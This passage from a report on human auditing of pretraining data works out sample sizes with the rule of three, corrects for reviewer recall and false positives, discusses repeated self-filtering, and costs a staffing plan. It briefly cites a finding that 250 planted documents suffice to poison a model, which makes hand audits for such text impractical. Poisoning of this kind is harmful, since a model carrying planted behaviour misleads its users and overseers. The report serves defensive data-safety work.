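*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If auditors find no harmful documents in a sample of *n*, they can be 95% confident that at most 3/*n* of the corpus is harmful. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to 29.5 billion documents.

| Most that could remain | Number in the corpus | Clean sample needed | Work at 400 a shift |
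|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 29.5 million | 3,000 | 7.5 shifts |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.95 million | 30,000 | 75 shifts |
| 1 in a million | 29,500 | 3 million | 33 person-years |
| 1 in 118 million | 250 | 354 million | 3,800 person-years |

Small audits can uncover serious problems. For *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues had volunteers check about 100 lines from each of 205 single-language collections in public web datasets. At least 15 collections contained no usable text, and in many others fewer than half of the sentences were acceptable. The volunteers were checking quality, not safety, and these faults are easy to spot. Even if all 100 lines in a sample had been clean, 3% of the text in that collection could still have been bad.

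A sample of 3,000 documents is plenty for abusive text, where a few percent may be tolerable, but even 30,000 may prove very little for hazardous technical text. If one document in 10,000 was hazardous before filtering, a sample of 30,000 from the unfiltered corpus would contain no hazardous documents 5% of the time. Confirming that a filter had removed 99% of the hazardous documents would take a sample of three million.

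Auditing for planted text by hand is impractical. Souly and colleagues found that 250 planted documents were enough for an attack, and ruling out that many would take 354 million readings, even if reviewers recognised planted text whenever they saw it.

Specialists can check for hazardous text with less work by applying the rule of three to the filter's recall. If they collect 300 hazardous documents that were not used to build the filter, and it flags all of them, they can be 95% confident that it misses at most 1% of such documents. This holds only for documents like the 300. If the specialists found them with the filter's own word list, as O'Brien and colleagues did with the web pages in one of their test sets, the result will overstate the filter's recall.

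Auditors also miss some harmful documents. If they notice only a share *r* of those in their sample, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*nr*). If *r* is 70%, they need about 43,000 documents instead of 30,000 to rule out a rate of one in 10,000. A developer can estimate *r* by hiding known harmful documents in the sample. But if auditors don't recognise some kind of harmful text at all, *r* is zero for that kind, and no sample is large enough to rule it out.

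False alarms need a different correction. If auditors flag a share *q* of the sample and wrongly flag a share *f* of harmless documents, then

estimated prevalence = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Suppose reviewers flag 5.5% of a sample, with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. Correcting for these errors gives an estimated prevalence of 4%. This method works for common material but not for rare material. If the true false-positive rate were 2.1%, the estimate would be off by about 0.1 percentage points, which is more than ten times the prevalence of something that occurs in one document in 10,000. To measure rare material, specialists would have to recheck every flag.

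Sampling by risk group makes an audit more informative. Suppose a filter has left 295,000 hazardous documents in the corpus, and 90% of them are among the 1% of documents that scored just below its threshold. A random sample of 10,000 documents from the whole corpus would probably contain no hazardous ones, while a sample of the same size from that 1% would contain about nine, which the developer could use to retrain the filter. To estimate the total, auditors sample both that 1% and the rest of the corpus, and weight each result by the size of its group.

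This helps reviewers find mistakes but doesn't much reduce the work needed to guarantee that few harmful documents remain. The low-scoring group still contains over 29 billion documents. Even if reviewers found nothing harmful in a sample of 10,000, the group could still contain nearly nine million harmful documents.

### Specialists for hazardous text

Few people can judge whether a laboratory method is dangerous, and a developer shouldn't necessarily let all of them see what the filter flags. Although most of the flagged documents are already public, the filter reduces billions of documents to a short list, and the specialists' labels show which of those are dangerous. Anyone who wanted to misuse the information would find that list much more useful than the open web.

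The risk that someone will leak or misuse what they read grows with the number of reviewers. If one person in 1,000 would do so, the chance of including at least one such person is 95% among the 3,000 people needed to check the shorter biology list, compared with 5% among 50 people.

A developer could check specialists' backgrounds, have them work on computers that can't copy files, and give each specialist a random part of the list for one subject. It should also delete the list when it no longer needs it. These precautions would delay the work and deter some good candidates, which is another reason to use specialists only for work that nobody else can do.

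Human reviewers' time is probably most valuable for labelling real documents. Chen and colleagues had no labelled real documents, and filter performance on their synthetic test documents did not reliably predict performance on the real corpus. Two specialists could each label 5,000 real documents on one subject in a combined 0.6 person-years, for about $84,000 at the expert rate of $85 an hour. Testing on these documents might not have predicted the results either, but it would have been fairer. The specialists should also look for hazardous documents that the filter scored as safe.

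### Filtering again and again

*If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026) proposes a way to clean a corpus with little human labour. A developer would train a model on the corpus, have it remove documents that break a written set of principles, train a new model on what remains, and repeat until the latest model would remove nothing from its own training data. People would then check a random sample of the final corpus, which Young argues is much easier than checking what a model has learned.

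If each round removes a share *r* of the remaining harmful documents, the share left after *k* rounds is (1 − *r*)ᵏ. If each round removed 90%, three rounds would leave one in 1,000 of the original harmful documents.

Young has not tested this in an experiment, and the calculation is optimistic because later rounds have to find what earlier ones missed. Suppose the first round misses 100 of 1,000 hazardous documents, and no version of the model would recognise 50 of those. The second round would leave about 55 and the third about 50, and further rounds would remove almost nothing. The process would still end with a model that finds nothing more to remove from its training data. Young's proof that the process ends requires only that filtering never adds documents, and does not show whether the remaining ones are safe.

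Young accepts that later rounds may achieve less, and that a model trained on clean text might get worse at recognising harmful text. The 4chan experiment by Li, Chen and colleagues gives some support to the second concern, since toxic text was easier to detect inside the model that had seen more of it. Young replies that harmful text might stand out more to a model that has rarely seen any, which is possible but untested.

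The claim about auditing depends on how rare the harmful text is. If it starts at 4% of the corpus, as toxic text might, auditors who found none in a sample of 3,000 documents could confirm that it now made up no more than 0.1%, which is probably better than a developer needs. Better filtering is harder for people to verify because they need larger samples to check for rarer text. If harmful text starts at one document in 10,000 and each round actually removes 90% of it, auditors would need a clean sample of 300,000 documents to confirm the first round's result, three million for the second and 30 million for the third.

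Auditors who judge documents one at a time would also miss dangerous combinations. Young's example is a chemistry textbook, a hardware catalogue and a logistics tutorial that are each acceptable but might together help someone make a weapon. Repeated filtering could make these combinations harder to notice, because it removes the documents that are obviously dangerous by themselves.

### A staffing plan for one corpus

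The plan below is for a corpus of 29.5 billion documents, the estimated size of Qwen3's. It assumes a person-year costs $20,000 for general reviewers, the price OpenAI paid Sama, and $136,000 for specialists and rule writers. Reviewers handle 70 documents a shift for labelling and specialist work, and 400 for general audits. "Hazardous" covers five subjects, including biology, chemistry and hacking.

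| Task | Amount of work | Person-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | 10 people for six months | 5 | $680,000 |
| Labelling abusive and illegal text | 2,000 documents in each of 50 languages, three people per document | 19 | $370,000 |
| Labelling hazardous text | 5,000 documents per subject, two specialists per document | 3 | $420,000 |
| Reviewing websites that lost many documents | 20,000 sites, half an hour each | 6 | $130,000 |
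| Deciding uncertain scientific documents | 20,000 per subject, one specialist per document | 6 | $850,000 |
| Auditing for abusive text | three audits of 30,000 documents, two people per document | 2 | $40,000 |
| Auditing near misses for hazardous text | 5,000 documents per subject, one specialist per document | 2 | $210,000 |
| Vetting, secure computers, vendors' fees for specialists, and reviewers' health care | an allowance | – | $1 million |
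| Total | | 43 | $3.7 million |

The amounts of work are judgements, and a developer could reasonably double or halve any of them. The total would still be a tiny fraction of the $24 billion cost of reading the corpus once. The total as estimated is about six times the cost of running a cheap filter, so people would cost more than the filter even in a plan that uses very few of them.

Three labellers in each of 50 languages would be 150 people, each working for about six weeks. If half of their documents were harmful, each labeller would read 1,000 harmful ones, compared with 46,000 a year for a full-time flag reviewer. Fifty part-time specialists, about ten in each subject, could do the 11 person-years of specialist work.

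The specialists should set aside at least 300 hazardous documents per subject to test the filter's recall. The plan doesn't pay for a random audit that could confirm the filter removed 99% of hazardous text. At 400 documents a shift, that audit would take specialists 33 person-years per subject and cost about $22 million for all five subjects. That rate allows about a minute per document, and few specialists could judge a scientific paper that quickly.

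It also does not include reviewers for planted text. Software would have to search for suspicious patterns across the corpus, and engineers could investigate what it found. To counter text about misbehaving AI, the developer would do better to spend money on adding examples of good behaviour.

The largest gap that more money could fill is language coverage. Qwen3's corpus had 119 languages and dialects, but this plan labels text in only 50. Labelling 2,000 documents in each of the others would cost about $510,000, if the developer could find three suitable readers for every language.
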